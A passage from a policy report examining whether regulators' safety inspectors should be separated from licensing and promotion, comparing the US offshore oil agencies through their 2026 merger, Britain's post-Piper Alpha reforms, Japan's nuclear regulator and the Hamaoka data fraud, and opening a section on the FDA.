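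The regulator at the time was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department had created in 1982 after congressional hearings about inefficiency in its offshore operations. *Reform in Real Time*, by the policy scholar Christopher Carrigan, puts the agency's staff at roughly 1,600. They leased federal waters to oil companies, collected the government's revenue, approved wells and inspected rigs.

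This gave the agency two reasons not to want a serious finding. Companies pay royalties on the oil they produce, so shutting down a well can cost the government money. It can also embarrass the engineer who approved the well. Most of the argument since 2010 has been about the conflict between income and safety. The conflict between approving wells and inspecting them has attracted much less attention, and neither reorganisation removed it.

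Engineers held most of the power inside MMS. Middlebury College's *Why Agencies Fail*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, reports that the law gave the head of field operations authority to approve exploration and drilling plans. Environmental scientists who wanted a plan changed had to work through him, so he decided how to handle objections to his own decisions.

### Overworked engineers and too few inspectors

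The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) describes in detail how the agency approved wells. A team of 64 interviewed more than 140 employees and surveyed nearly 400. Engineers in the district offices handled applications to drill new wells and modify existing ones. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify wells rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, partly because hurricanes had damaged many wells and companies were plugging others before the next storm. The engineer who handled most of them had a backlog of about 400 applications and could not take leave or attend training.

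Companies also telephoned for approvals at night. The agency had advised the engineers on call in the Gulf not to open its well databases from home, for security reasons. One engineer described making an educated guess without a technical drawing. The inspector general found no evidence that overwork had led to an improper approval, but thought overwork made mistakes more likely.

District engineers could also approve a "departure", which let a company deviate from the regulations. The Gulf region had approved 3,370 drilling applications since 2005, and about a fifth included at least one departure. Interviews suggested that engineers might be approving some departures without proper justification, and departures for deepwater wells were a particular concern.

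Departures change the standard that inspectors apply. An inspector who finds equipment that breaks a rule may learn that an engineer has already excused the company from that rule. There is then no violation to record, and the inspector can pursue the problem only by challenging a colleague's judgement.

The agency had far too few inspectors, some of them were poorly trained, and they lacked clear ethics rules, according to Petroleum News' *Agency needs more inspectors* (2010), which summarised the same report. The Society of Environmental Journalists highlighted the report's finding that supervisors sometimes gave inspectors too little support in resisting industry influence. An inspector who expects no backing in an argument with a company has a reason to leave things out, though this doesn't show that supervisors altered findings.

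President Obama set up a separate inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that the Commission's staff criticised the inspectors' outdated training and the regulator's closeness to the industry. William Reilly, the Commission's co-chairman, said that regulators and inspectors had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology.

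Low pay made better-qualified people hard to recruit. The inspector general described this problem among engineers in the Pacific region, where few qualified people applied for government jobs because oil companies paid more. Most of the region's permit staff were also close to retirement. Oil companies would probably have offered higher salaries to inspectors with the skills they wanted, too.

Poor training lowers detection, as shorter inspections can. If inspectors in the earlier example detected only 30% of serious defects, about 7.2% of clean reports would be wrong even if nobody suppressed any findings. That is worse than the 6.3% when managers suppressed half the findings of better inspectors.

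### The split left drilling permits with the inspectors

Ken Salazar, then Interior Secretary, ordered the break-up of MMS on 19 May 2010, a month after the explosion. The Interior Department first moved revenue collection to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue and kept the remaining work together in a temporary bureau, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE). The bureau's organisation chart from December 2010 still has both a leasing division and offshore regulatory programmes (BOEMRE, 2010).

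In October 2011 the department divided the temporary bureau in two. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing, the evaluation of oil and gas resources, and environmental review. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety and enforcement.

BSEE also approved permits to drill. The Interior Department's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) refers readers to BSEE for the status of well permits and to BOEM for exploration and development plans. The split therefore separated leasing from safety but left one bureau responsible for both drilling permits and inspections.

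| Task | Before the 2010 order | October 2011 to July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing the seabed | MMS | BOEM | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Approving exploration plans | MMS | BOEM | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Approving permits to drill | MMS | BSEE | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Inspecting rigs and platforms | MMS | BSEE | Marine Minerals Administration |
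| Collecting revenue | MMS | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

An exploration plan is also a form of permission, and from 2011 inspectors no longer worked for the bureau that approved it. But a serious finding on a rig is more likely to discredit the drilling permit than the plan. An engineer who approves a permit is accepting the design of one well, whereas a plan covers everything a company intends to do on a lease and the effects on the surrounding area.

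The separation between the two bureaus was also limited, because their directors both reported to the assistant secretary for land and minerals management. The OCS Safety Oversight Board, a panel that Salazar set up after the blowout, explained in 2010 that only the revenue office reported to a different assistant secretary. The United States kept its offshore inspectors in the department that sold the leases, unlike Britain, which had moved its inspectors out of its energy ministry after an earlier disaster.

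For offshore wind, the separation came only in 2023, when the department transferred safety oversight from BOEM, the leasing bureau, to BSEE (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

### What inspection totals cannot show

The Interior Department publishes inspection counts, but these are a poor guide to whether the split improved inspectors' findings. Its budget summary, *Marine Minerals Administration* (2026), reports more than 10,500 offshore inspections in the 2025 fiscal year. The order that created the merged agency lists about 11,980 oil and gas inspections in 2025. The two totals may cover different twelve-month periods or use different definitions. With nearly 1,300 structures offshore, either total averages at least eight inspections per structure, so many inspections were probably narrow checks.

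Neither document reports how many serious defects the inspectors found. An agency could do more inspections but find fewer defects in each, especially if its managers rewarded the number of inspections.

The budget request gives more detail on one small programme. In 2025, BSEE carried out 58 inspections focused on particular risks, including safety devices that operators had bypassed. It then published a safety alert about the bypassed devices, with six recommendations, so at least some unwelcome findings reached the public. But a general alert to the industry is easier to publish than a finding that an engineer should not have approved a particular well, so the alert is weak evidence that BSEE would publish findings of that kind.

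Changes in accident or penalty figures after 2011 would be difficult to interpret. While the department was restructuring, it also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers (the valves that seal a well in an emergency), required companies to run safety management systems, and expanded inspection. Any of these changes could explain a fall in accidents, and a rise in violations could simply reflect the fact that there were more rules.

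A better test would compare serious defects per inspection on similar rigs before and after the split, grading defects by the same rules in both periods. It would also count how often BSEE inspectors criticised something that BSEE engineers had approved. A low count could mean that the engineers were careful, or that inspectors avoided contradicting people in their own bureau.

### Were the combined mandates to blame?

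In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan argues that combining mandates in one agency was not the main cause of MMS's failure. His *Reform in Real Time* links the decision to break up the agency to how the public and politicians wanted the government to balance oil production, revenue and environmental protection. If politicians mainly wanted more drilling and gave the regulator too few staff to keep up, a separate inspectorate would have faced much the same shortages and pressure.

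The National Commission gave more weight to structure. MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, according to a passage quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The Commission also found that giving one office both leasing and safety duties created a "confusion of goals" and left the office more open to outside pressure.

Much of the inspector general's evidence fits Carrigan's view better. Hurricanes, high industry salaries and the rapid move into deeper water would have strained any inspectorate, whether or not its parent agency sold leases. Supervisors' failure to support their inspectors fits the Commission's account, but lease income wasn't necessarily the reason. The supervisors may have wanted to avoid quarrels with companies they dealt with every week.

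The shortage of inspectors could support either side. Congress may have refused to pay for more, which would fit Carrigan's argument, or the leaders of MMS may have put leasing first because they also had to bring in revenue. Comparing their budget requests for inspection with what Congress granted would help settle this.

The two accounts also overlap, because the Commission evidently thought that political pressure was part of the problem. Its foreword called for changes to the structure of oversight to ensure regulators' "political autonomy". Carrigan's argument is a good reason to have expected only modest benefits from the split, but a much weaker reason to reverse it, because a badly staffed inspectorate can still get worse if its head is also responsible for selling leases.

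### The case for merging the bureaus again

The first Trump administration considered reuniting the two bureaus but did not. On 3 April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would combine them as the Marine Minerals Administration (*Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration*, 2026). Doug Burgum, the Interior Secretary, promised clearer coordination and "more integrated oversight". On 10 July he signed the order creating the agency, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*.

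Burgum argued in the order that the two bureaus duplicated senior managers, computer systems and support staff, although they already shared premises in several cities. According to the budget request, a single agency could also review plans and permits in one process, without the formal agreements the bureaus had used to coordinate. These are real savings, and better coordination could help safety too. For example, a leasing geologist may know that a reservoir is under high pressure, which the engineer reviewing the well or the inspector visiting the rig also needs to know.

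The industry had similar reasons for supporting the merger. Erik Milito of the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, said two overlapping agencies applying the same law could cause inconsistency and delay, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior Department to merge offshore oil and gas regulatory agencies* (2026). Some industry veterans and analysts expected much faster permits, as Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals* reports. But Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), denied that oil companies were behind the plan and said people had discussed the idea ever since the split.

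The department also argued that the original split had addressed the wrong problem. In the order, Burgum wrote that reviews of Deepwater Horizon had traced its root causes mainly to the companies' operational failures and not to how MMS was organised. The National Commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, but in the same conclusions it called for fundamental reform of the structure of regulatory oversight. Inspectors are there to catch companies' mistakes, so the fact that companies made them does not rule out failures by the regulator.

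Burgum accepted part of the case for separation. He left the revenue office outside the new agency because he saw a conflict of interest in having the same people collect money from drilling and regulate it. But the officials who sell the leases that generate that money now share a director with the inspectors.

### Who the inspectors will work for

The order puts one director in charge of leasing, permits, inspections and enforcement. The director reports to the assistant secretary who oversaw both former bureaus, so the reporting lines for leasing and inspection now meet one level lower. Previously, a leasing official who objected to something BSEE had done would have had to persuade BSEE's director or appeal to the assistant secretary. One director can now settle such a dispute inside the agency, where outsiders are less likely to learn of it.

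The merger makes less difference to permits and inspections, because their reporting lines already met inside BSEE, and it could even improve the arrangement. Burgum gave the director nine months, until 10 April 2027, to decide how to distribute inspectors and permit staff and to set "clear internal lines of authority" for enforcement. The director could appoint a chief inspector with separate staff, as the NRC did for operating reactors, and put the engineers who approve wells in another office. That would separate permitting from inspection for the first time, but the order doesn't require it.

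The inspectors' independence depends largely on the regional offices in New Orleans, Camarillo and Anchorage. The budget request describes these offices as managing leasing, carrying out analysis and dealing with interested groups, a description that does not mention inspection. If regional directors manage both leasing staff and inspectors, they could assign and appraise the people whose findings might disrupt their own leasing programme. If inspectors report to a national chief instead, regional directors would have less power to pressure them.

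Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, has said that the new agency could still focus on safety if the department designed it properly. The lead investigator for the National Commission called the merger "exceedingly reckless". Both views appear in an E&E News article, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), on Rep. Jared Huffman's website. The two may disagree less than they seem to, since Cruickshank's condition depends on choices that the director had not yet made at the time.

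### Fewer staff and more to inspect

The two bureaus employed about 1,500 people under the Biden administration, according to E&E News reporting republished by Saving Seafood (2026). They had the equivalent of 1,304 full-time staff in 2025 and 1,096 in 2026. The 2027 budget request would leave the merged agency with 874, a fifth fewer than in 2026 and a third fewer than in 2025.

Burgum told a congressional hearing in May that he wanted "more inspectors". He said that centralising communications, computing and personnel staff in his own office was intended to put more people in the jobs that mattered. In his order, he also told the director to expand and modernise the inspection programme. These plans are difficult to check against the budget request, because it combines leasing, permits, inspections and enforcement in one line. Funding for that line would fall from $234.9 million to $186.2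 million, and its staff from 722 to 579.

The request includes six new engineers in the Gulf region to speed up permit reviews. It lists 109 of the lost posts as a general reduction, without breaking them down by occupation. The published total therefore does not show whether the government would cut inspectors, keep their number steady or hire more.

Part of the money from inspection fees would also go to licensing. The department expects companies to pay about $37.1 million in these fees in 2027. Under the proposed budget law, at least half of what the agency spends from them must go towards expanding capacity and speeding up offshore development, including the review of drilling permits. Inspectors have some useful protection because companies cannot withhold the fees to punish them. But an agency short of staff would have to spend much of its inspection income on approving more wells,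 which it would then also have to inspect.

The workload is growing as well. Oil production in the Gulf rose from 1.1 million barrels a day to nearly 2 million in a decade, and Congress has ordered at least 30 more lease sales there by 2040. The new agency must also prepare for the country's first offshore mining industry. Experienced inspectors who spend time learning to oversee mining will have less time for rigs.

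### Objections and a request for an audit

The environmental group NRDC warned in its statement *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that the merger would bring back the old agency's conflicts of interest. The statement credited the National Commission with recommending the split, but Salazar ordered it days before Obama created the Commission, whose members later asked for reforms that went further.

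Rep. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, made a different mistake after Burgum signed the order, referring in a statement published by his office to safety oversight that "Congress established" after the disaster. Salazar had created BSEE by a secretary's order, and Burgum used another to abolish it. The bureau's inspectors had no more legal protection for their separate status than the NRC's regional offices had.

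Congress still controls the funding, and the department asked it for authority to transfer funds to the new agency. In April, Senator Jeff Merkley accused Burgum of breaking the law by failing to notify Congress in advance. As of July, the House spending bill for 2027 did not mention the merger and still funded the two bureaus separately. It would cut BOEM's spending by 20% and BSEE's by 11%.

On 8 July, two days before Burgum signed the order, Huffman and three other Democrats asked the GAO to examine the plan. In their letter, released by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026), they noted that about 95% of US offshore production now comes from deep water, where accidents are harder to control. They asked whether the department had set measurable goals for the merger, planned to preserve oversight during the transition and made sure it had enough staff and scientific expertise.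 They also asked about undue outside influence on its science and about consultation over seabed mining.

The answers to these questions would reveal a good deal about resources, but none of the questions directly covers who will assign and appraise inspectors, who can overrule them, or how the agency will handle a finding against a well that its own engineers approved. The GAO confirmed receiving the request and said it was still deciding whether to take it up.

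### The new agency's first months

The merged agency's most prominent early actions have concerned development. gCaptain's *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale Under New Marine* reports that in July the agency proposed terms for a sale of seabed mining leases off American Samoa. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Sets Date for First Seabed Mining Lease Auction* reports that the agency later scheduled the auction for 19 November and that the environmental law group Earthjustice sued to stop it. Lease sales attract more attention than routine inspections, so these announcements are weak evidence of how the agency divides its effort.

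A proposal in August bears more directly on safety. The agency would loosen several requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including those on relief rigs and on real-time monitoring of blowout preventers (gCaptain, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). The Interior Department had promised "no regulatory rollbacks" on its web page about the merger, *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*. It could reply that this promise covered only the transition, and that the proposal preserves its power to impose extra safeguards. If the change takes effect, inspectors will have fewer violations to record on Arctic rigs, even if the rigs are no safer.

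The agency will also help decide what companies must do with old platforms. In September, President Trump told it to set up a programme for leaving disused platforms in the sea, and the department plans a rule in 2027 that would make toppling them onto the seabed the standard method. Removing one of the largest can cost more than $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Offshore oil rigs could be 'toppled' off California under Trump plan* (2026). The proposal would benefit the industry, but some marine scientists also favour leaving the structures because fish and other animals live on them.

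The first acting director was Matt Giacona, who had joined the government from an industry lobbying job. In October 2025, while he was running BOEM, House Democrats asked the inspector general to investigate his contacts with former clients (Stevenson, 2025, *House Dems request ethics probe of acting BOEM director*). By October 2026 Mike Olsen had replaced him, also in an acting role. The order requires whoever holds the post in July 2027 to report to Burgum on what the agency has done to improve safety and inspection, but it does not require anyone to publish that report.

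## Britain after Piper Alpha and Japan after Fukushima: inspectors moved out of energy ministries

The United States has now put its offshore inspectors back under the officials who sell leases, but Britain moved its offshore inspectors out of the energy ministry in 1991. Until then, the Department of Energy licensed North Sea oil and gas fields, tried to maximise their output and inspected the platforms. Until 2012, Japan's nuclear inspectors worked for the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Both governments moved their inspectors only after a disaster, although a British committee had debated the change eight years before Piper Alpha.

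### Britain's decision in 1980 to leave the inspectors where they were

The Labour government set up the committee in September 1978 under J. H. Burgoyne, a safety consultant, to examine the Department of Energy's offshore safety rules. It met 40 times and made 62 recommendations, according to Hansard (1980), the record of British parliamentary debates. Its members were divided over which department should be in charge, although its terms of reference did not cover that question.

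Three agencies then shared responsibility for offshore safety, and their rules overlapped and sometimes conflicted. The whole committee wanted one agency to take the lead, and the majority chose the Department of Energy's petroleum engineering division. Two trade union officials, R. Lyons and J. Miller, dissented in favour of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated large industrial plants on land. They saw a possible conflict of interest in a department that both sponsored an industry and looked after its safety. The other members included two consultants to the oil industry and the managing director of Lloyd's Register, a company that certified platforms and answered to the department for that work.

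The Conservatives had taken office by the time the committee reported, and they sided with its majority. Hamish Gray, the energy minister, argued that no other part of government had engineers who understood offshore platforms. The inspectors also needed constant access to the department's geologists and reservoir engineers, who were in short supply.

Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, replied that the same experts could work for whichever body took over. He also raised what this report calls credibility, saying that people bereaved by North Sea accidents needed a lot of convincing that nobody had overlooked a mistake or spared someone who deserved blame. Gray answered that he had heard no such complaint on his visits to platforms.

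The government did give the HSE a part in making policy. The petroleum engineering division would take its proposals to the HSE's management board and then to the commission that supervised the HSE, and the commission would advise the energy secretary. The division would also enforce general workplace safety law offshore on the HSE's behalf. The Department of Energy took effective charge on 16 February 1981, when four HSE inspectors joined it on secondment (Hansard 1981). The inspectors' managers were still officials of the department that wanted the oil.

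### An inspection weeks before the fire

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform tried to start a pump that was out of service for maintenance. They did not know another crew had removed a safety valve from its relief line. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reached this account without much of the physical evidence, which was still on the seabed. He blamed poor communication between shifts and a breakdown of the permit-to-work system, which is meant to stop one crew using equipment that another is repairing.

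The Department of Energy had inspected the platform in June 1987 and June 1988. In his 1990 report, which Vielvoye (1990) quotes, Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". He allowed for inspectors checking only a sample of the platform, but they had still missed several obvious deficiencies. He doubted that inspections of this type could ever show whether a company was managing safety well.

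The department already knew about one of the weaknesses. A worker had died in an accident in September 1987, and the department's investigation led to the prosecution of the operator, Occidental. John Wakeham, then energy secretary, told MPs that the permit system had broken down in that accident too (Hansard, 1990). Neither the investigation nor the prosecution had made the platform safe.

The inspectors were also overstretched. Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, said in 1990 that the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster, or about 27 installations per inspector. In a later debate he put the number of inspectors at six (Hansard, 1991). Wakeham said the number had doubled to 60 since 1980, so the two men were probably counting different jobs or different years. Wakeham conceded that the department had struggled to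 recruit, and said he had raised pay by 23%.

Dobson quoted Cullen's finding that the inspectors were "inadequately trained, guided and led". The department had investigated only 40% of fatal and serious accidents. Between 1987 and 1989 its routine inspections led to no prosecutions, while accidents led to seven. These figures suggest that the department often learned of serious faults after someone had been hurt, although routine inspections seldom lead to prosecution anywhere.

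These are mostly failures to detect defects, and none of them shows that a manager softened a finding. A clean report from inspectors this overstretched would have been weak evidence of safety no matter whom they reported to.

### Why Cullen chose the HSE

In 2013, an MP looking back on the disaster described a conflict between the department's responsibility for maximising production and its duty as a regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2013). Ministers gave a different account when Cullen reported. Wakeham said that Cullen had preferred the HSE "on balance", had not based his decision on independence, and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Colin Moynihan, a junior energy minister, told MPs that the transfer was "on organisational grounds, not to secure independence" (Hansard, 1991).

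Both men had reasons to read Cullen's report in the department's favour, since their party had kept the inspectors there. Wakeham also said that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of the inspections "in its own terms", which is hard to reconcile with the word "superficial". But the criticisms Dobson drew from the report were also largely about competence. He said that, in Cullen's view, the department had set offshore safety back by many years, cut it off from modern practice on land and learned nothing from Norway.

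The HSE later gave a similar explanation. When it reorganised its offshore work, its deputy chief executive, Kevin Myers, wrote that responsibility for offshore safety had originally been transferred to the HSE partly because it could bring in expertise from other hazardous industries, according to Out-Law.

Moynihan also argued that Cullen would never have suggested moving the same inspectors to the HSE if they had failed to put safety first. This argument fails because, if the trouble lay with their managers, giving the same inspectors new ones would be a sensible remedy. It is also what Dalyell had said the government could do in 1980.

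Piper Alpha is therefore weaker evidence for separation than its reputation suggests. The case resembles that of the US offshore regulator, where, by Carrigan's account, scarce staff and political priorities mattered more than the combination of duties. Cullen found no evidence of bias, which does not rule out self-censorship but gives no reason to think it caused the disaster.

### More money, more inspectors and a new decision to defend

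The HSE took over offshore safety on 1 April 1991. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992) describes the first year of its offshore division, which he led. Its staff grew from about 100 to 226, including 108 inspectors, and he was aiming for about 400 by 1994. The government promised to raise the budget from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95. New rules came in at the same time, so, as with the American split of 2011, it is hard to attribute any later improvement in safety to the change of management.

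The most important of these rules required a "safety case" for every installation. The operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It must also show that its management system is adequate and that workers would have a temporary refuge in a fire. The HSE must accept the case before the installation can lawfully operate. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) explains that an operator can then be prosecuted for failing to follow the procedures it wrote, which gives inspectors a standard designed for that particular platform.

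Accepting safety cases also gave the HSE decisions of its own to defend. According to Moynihan, the Department of Energy's approval of a plan to develop a field had carried no safety clearance, formal or informal. When the HSE accepts a safety case, it accepts that the company's arrangements are adequate, and its inspectors may later find that they are not. In this report's terms, the HSE staff who accept safety cases are licensing officials. Cullen's reform separated inspectors from the officials who wanted oil produced, but put them in the same organisation as these licensing officials.

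Britain could have avoided combining approval with inspection. On land, chemical plants had to submit similar reports, but the HSE did not formally accept them and instead asked for improvements until it was satisfied. An advisory committee had warned in 1979 that strict licensing tended to shift responsibility away from the operator. Cullen recommended formal acceptance anyway because of the special dangers offshore. Barrell added that it would be inconsistent to make a company demonstrate its safety and then neither accept nor reject the demonstration. He also thought that workers who could not easily escape deserved the extra assurance. These are good reasons for formal approval, and an agency that understands the hazards well enough to inspect a platform is the obvious one to approve it, so the two jobs tend to end up together.

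### Norway, the European directive and Britain since

Norway complicates the case for separation. Cullen thought the Department of Energy should have learned from Norway's petroleum directorate, which in the 1980s managed oil resources as well as safety. Norway did not move safety to a new authority until 2004, so a combined regulator was evidently the better model for years.

The European Union made the separation a general rule in its 2013 directive on offshore safety, adopted after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Article 8 requires member states to keep safety regulation independent of economic development, revenue collection, and the licensing of companies to explore for and produce oil and gas. Under the same article, the safety authority both accepts companies' reports on major hazards and carries out inspections, as in Britain.

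Britain never moved all its inspectors out of the energy ministry. *Triennial Review Report* (Temple, 2014) describes environmental inspectors who worked in a unit of the Department of Energy and Climate Change responsible for energy development. They visited installations to check compliance with pollution rules that their colleagues administered. Scotland's Independent Expert Commission on Oil and Gas listed the same division of work, with a third agency handling emergency response at sea. Licensing has since passed to a separate body, now called the North Sea Transition Authority. The HSE and the energy ministry's environmental regulator jointly oversee the risk of major accidents.

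The HSE's offshore division also lost its separate identity. Cullen had recommended a distinct body whose chief would report directly to the head of the HSE, but in 2013 the HSE merged the division with its work on gas, pipelines and mines. The union leader Bob Crow called this "clearly a cost-cutting measure", while an HSE spokeswoman told Energy Voice that the merger increased the resources for offshore work. Myers said that offshore staff would make up more than three-quarters of the new division.

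Expertise remained scarce after the inspectors moved to the HSE. Temple found that 29% of the HSE's 34 process safety engineers, who specialise in preventing leaks and explosions, were over 60 in 2012. The government had also told the HSE to cut its grant by at least 35% over four years, although fees from offshore companies covered some of its costs.

### Japan's inspectors inside the industry ministry

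Before the 2011 disaster, Japan's main nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It reviewed applications to build reactors and inspected the finished plants. NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, so a NISA official who acted against a plant could obstruct his own ministry's policy.

An earlier case had shown how the government might treat an unwelcome finding. In 2000 a contractor who had inspected a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi told the authorities that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had falsified inspection records. Officials gave the company material that revealed who he was. TEPCO admitted to falsifying records in 2002. Officials had to raise the allegation with the company eventually, but they did not need to identify the contractor, and exposing him gave others in the industry a reason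 not to report problems.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three of the plant's reactors. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators, who had come to serve the companies they were supposed to control. It thought NISA lacked expertise as well as independence, and so relied too much on the companies' knowledge.

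The IAEA pointed out other faults in its 2015 report on the accident, summarised in *The Safety Culture of the Regulator* (McBride, 2021). Several Japanese organisations regulated nuclear safety, and it was unclear which could issue binding instructions without delay. The inspection programme was so rigid that inspectors could not always check the right things at the right time or look for new problems. Japan's rules on reassessing hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis fell short of international practice.

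A new reporting line could reduce capture, but it would not help an inspector whose timetable and checklist were fixed by law. Cullen had similarly suggested that British inspections might have failed even with enough inspectors.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA is administratively part of the environment ministry, but it is a commission with its own legal powers. The prime minister appoints its chairman and four other members with parliament's consent, and no minister directs their decisions on safety.

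Many of the NRA's first employees came from NISA, much as Britain's offshore inspectors had moved to the HSE. Japan therefore added a rule that Britain had not needed, barring staff of the NRA's secretariat from returning to the parts of government that promote nuclear power. Japanese civil servants usually move between posts throughout their careers, and an inspector who expected to return to the industry ministry would have had a reason to avoid offending it.

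The law allowed exceptions during the first five years for staff with pressing reasons to return. That probably made it easier to staff the new agency, since some experts might otherwise have refused to join. But it also meant the protection was weakest while the NRA was writing its new safety rules and beginning to review the idle reactors.

The IAEA's safety standards require governments to make the regulator effectively independent in its safety decisions and to separate it from bodies whose interests could unduly influence it. In the foreword to its review of Britain's nuclear regulator, the IAEA (2006) adds that national law should also ensure the regulator's legal powers. When an IAEA mission reviewed Japan's regulator, the NRA, in 2016, the promotional ministry no longer ran it, but the mission still urged Japan to change its laws so that inspections could be more effective. Japan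 began a more flexible inspection programme in 2020.

Neither country separated approval from inspection.

| Task | Britain before 1991 | Britain from 1991 | Japan before 2012 | Japan from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting the industry | Department of Energy | Energy ministry | Industry ministry | Industry ministry |
| Deciding whether an installation is safe enough to operate | Department of Energy, using certifying companies | HSE | NISA, in the industry ministry | NRA |
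| Inspecting it afterwards | Department of Energy | HSE | NISA, in the industry ministry | NRA |

The NRA has more at stake in its approvals than the HSE does. Japan shut down its reactors after the disaster, and the NRA decides which of them meet the stricter rules and may restart. Each decision gets national attention. A serious finding at a restarted plant would embarrass the five commissioners, who are also in charge of the inspectors.

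### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

The NRA recently faced evidence against one of its own decisions. Chubu Electric Power applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on the coast of central Japan, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. The NRA broadly approved this estimate in September 2023 and approved the corresponding tsunami estimate a year later, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

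Chubu told the NRA that it simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to their average. But its employees first chose the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average, as Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains.

This is hard to spot. Suppose a company runs 100 simulations, and the strength of the shaking ranges evenly from 80 to 160, with an average of 120. Twenty runs picked at random will usually average between 110 and 130. If the company wants to report 100, it can choose a run of that strength and take the other 19 from the weaker half, which also averages about 100. The regulator then sees 20 genuine runs with the reported one in the middle. It could discover the trick only by checking a record of all 100 runs or repeating the simulations itself.

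The NRA learned in February 2025 from a whistleblower, not its own reviewers, that Chubu might have used data different from what it had presented, according to The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. The NRA's secretariat interviewed the whistleblower and met the company several times, a much better response than the contractor had received in 2000. Chubu admitted the misconduct in December. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, announced in January 2026 that the agency would scrap its review, as The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026) reports.

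The NRA suspended the review about ten months after the tip. It needed time to confirm a technical allegation, and both reactors were shut down, so the delay did not put anyone at immediate risk. But for most of 2025 the public could not have known that the agency had reason to doubt an estimate it had approved.

The industry ministry also ordered Chubu to explain the cause and propose ways to prevent it from happening again (The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data*). The ministry wants reactors to restart, but it did not try to play down the case in public.

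Chubu appointed outside lawyers to investigate. In September they found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, and could not reach a conclusion on the other 17 because too few records survived. *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that employees had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data. The findings are easier to believe, even though Chubu chose the investigators, because they were so damaging to the company. The president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its applications.

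In late November Chubu submitted an improvement plan, according to Nippon.com's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). A few days later 张 (2026), in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, relayed Japanese media reports that the NRA's secretariat had given the case the most serious of its four grades and that a penalty was expected before the end of the year.

The NRA therefore recorded a serious finding that undermined its own approval, even though it had both reviewed the data and investigated the fraud. It deserves credit for this, but the circumstances made the finding easier to record. The reactors were not running, the agency had not yet given final permission, and it could fairly say that the company had deceived it. The NRA would find it harder to admit that its reviewers had misjudged genuine data, particularly at a plant it had already allowed to restart.

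Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, suggested that too few people inside Chubu understood the calculations well enough to check their colleagues' work. Reviewers at the NRA had the same specialised material for years. To find out whether the reviewers could have caught the fraud, someone who took no part in the review would have to examine what they asked for and accepted. That person could then check the earthquake estimates that the NRA has approved at other plants.

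## The US drug regulator: a safety office given an equal say but not independence

One FDA office approves new drugs, and another watches for harm once patients are taking them, which FDA staff have done for decades. In this report's terms, the safety office's reviewers are inspectors and their analyses are findings. But in 2004 they could only advise the office that had approved the drug, which decided whether to act.

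### Why only the approval office could act

The Office of New Drugs approved medicines, and the Office of Drug Safety, later renamed the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, monitored them. Both belonged to the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. Each had its own director, and their reporting lines met at the head of the Center, so the separation was internal.

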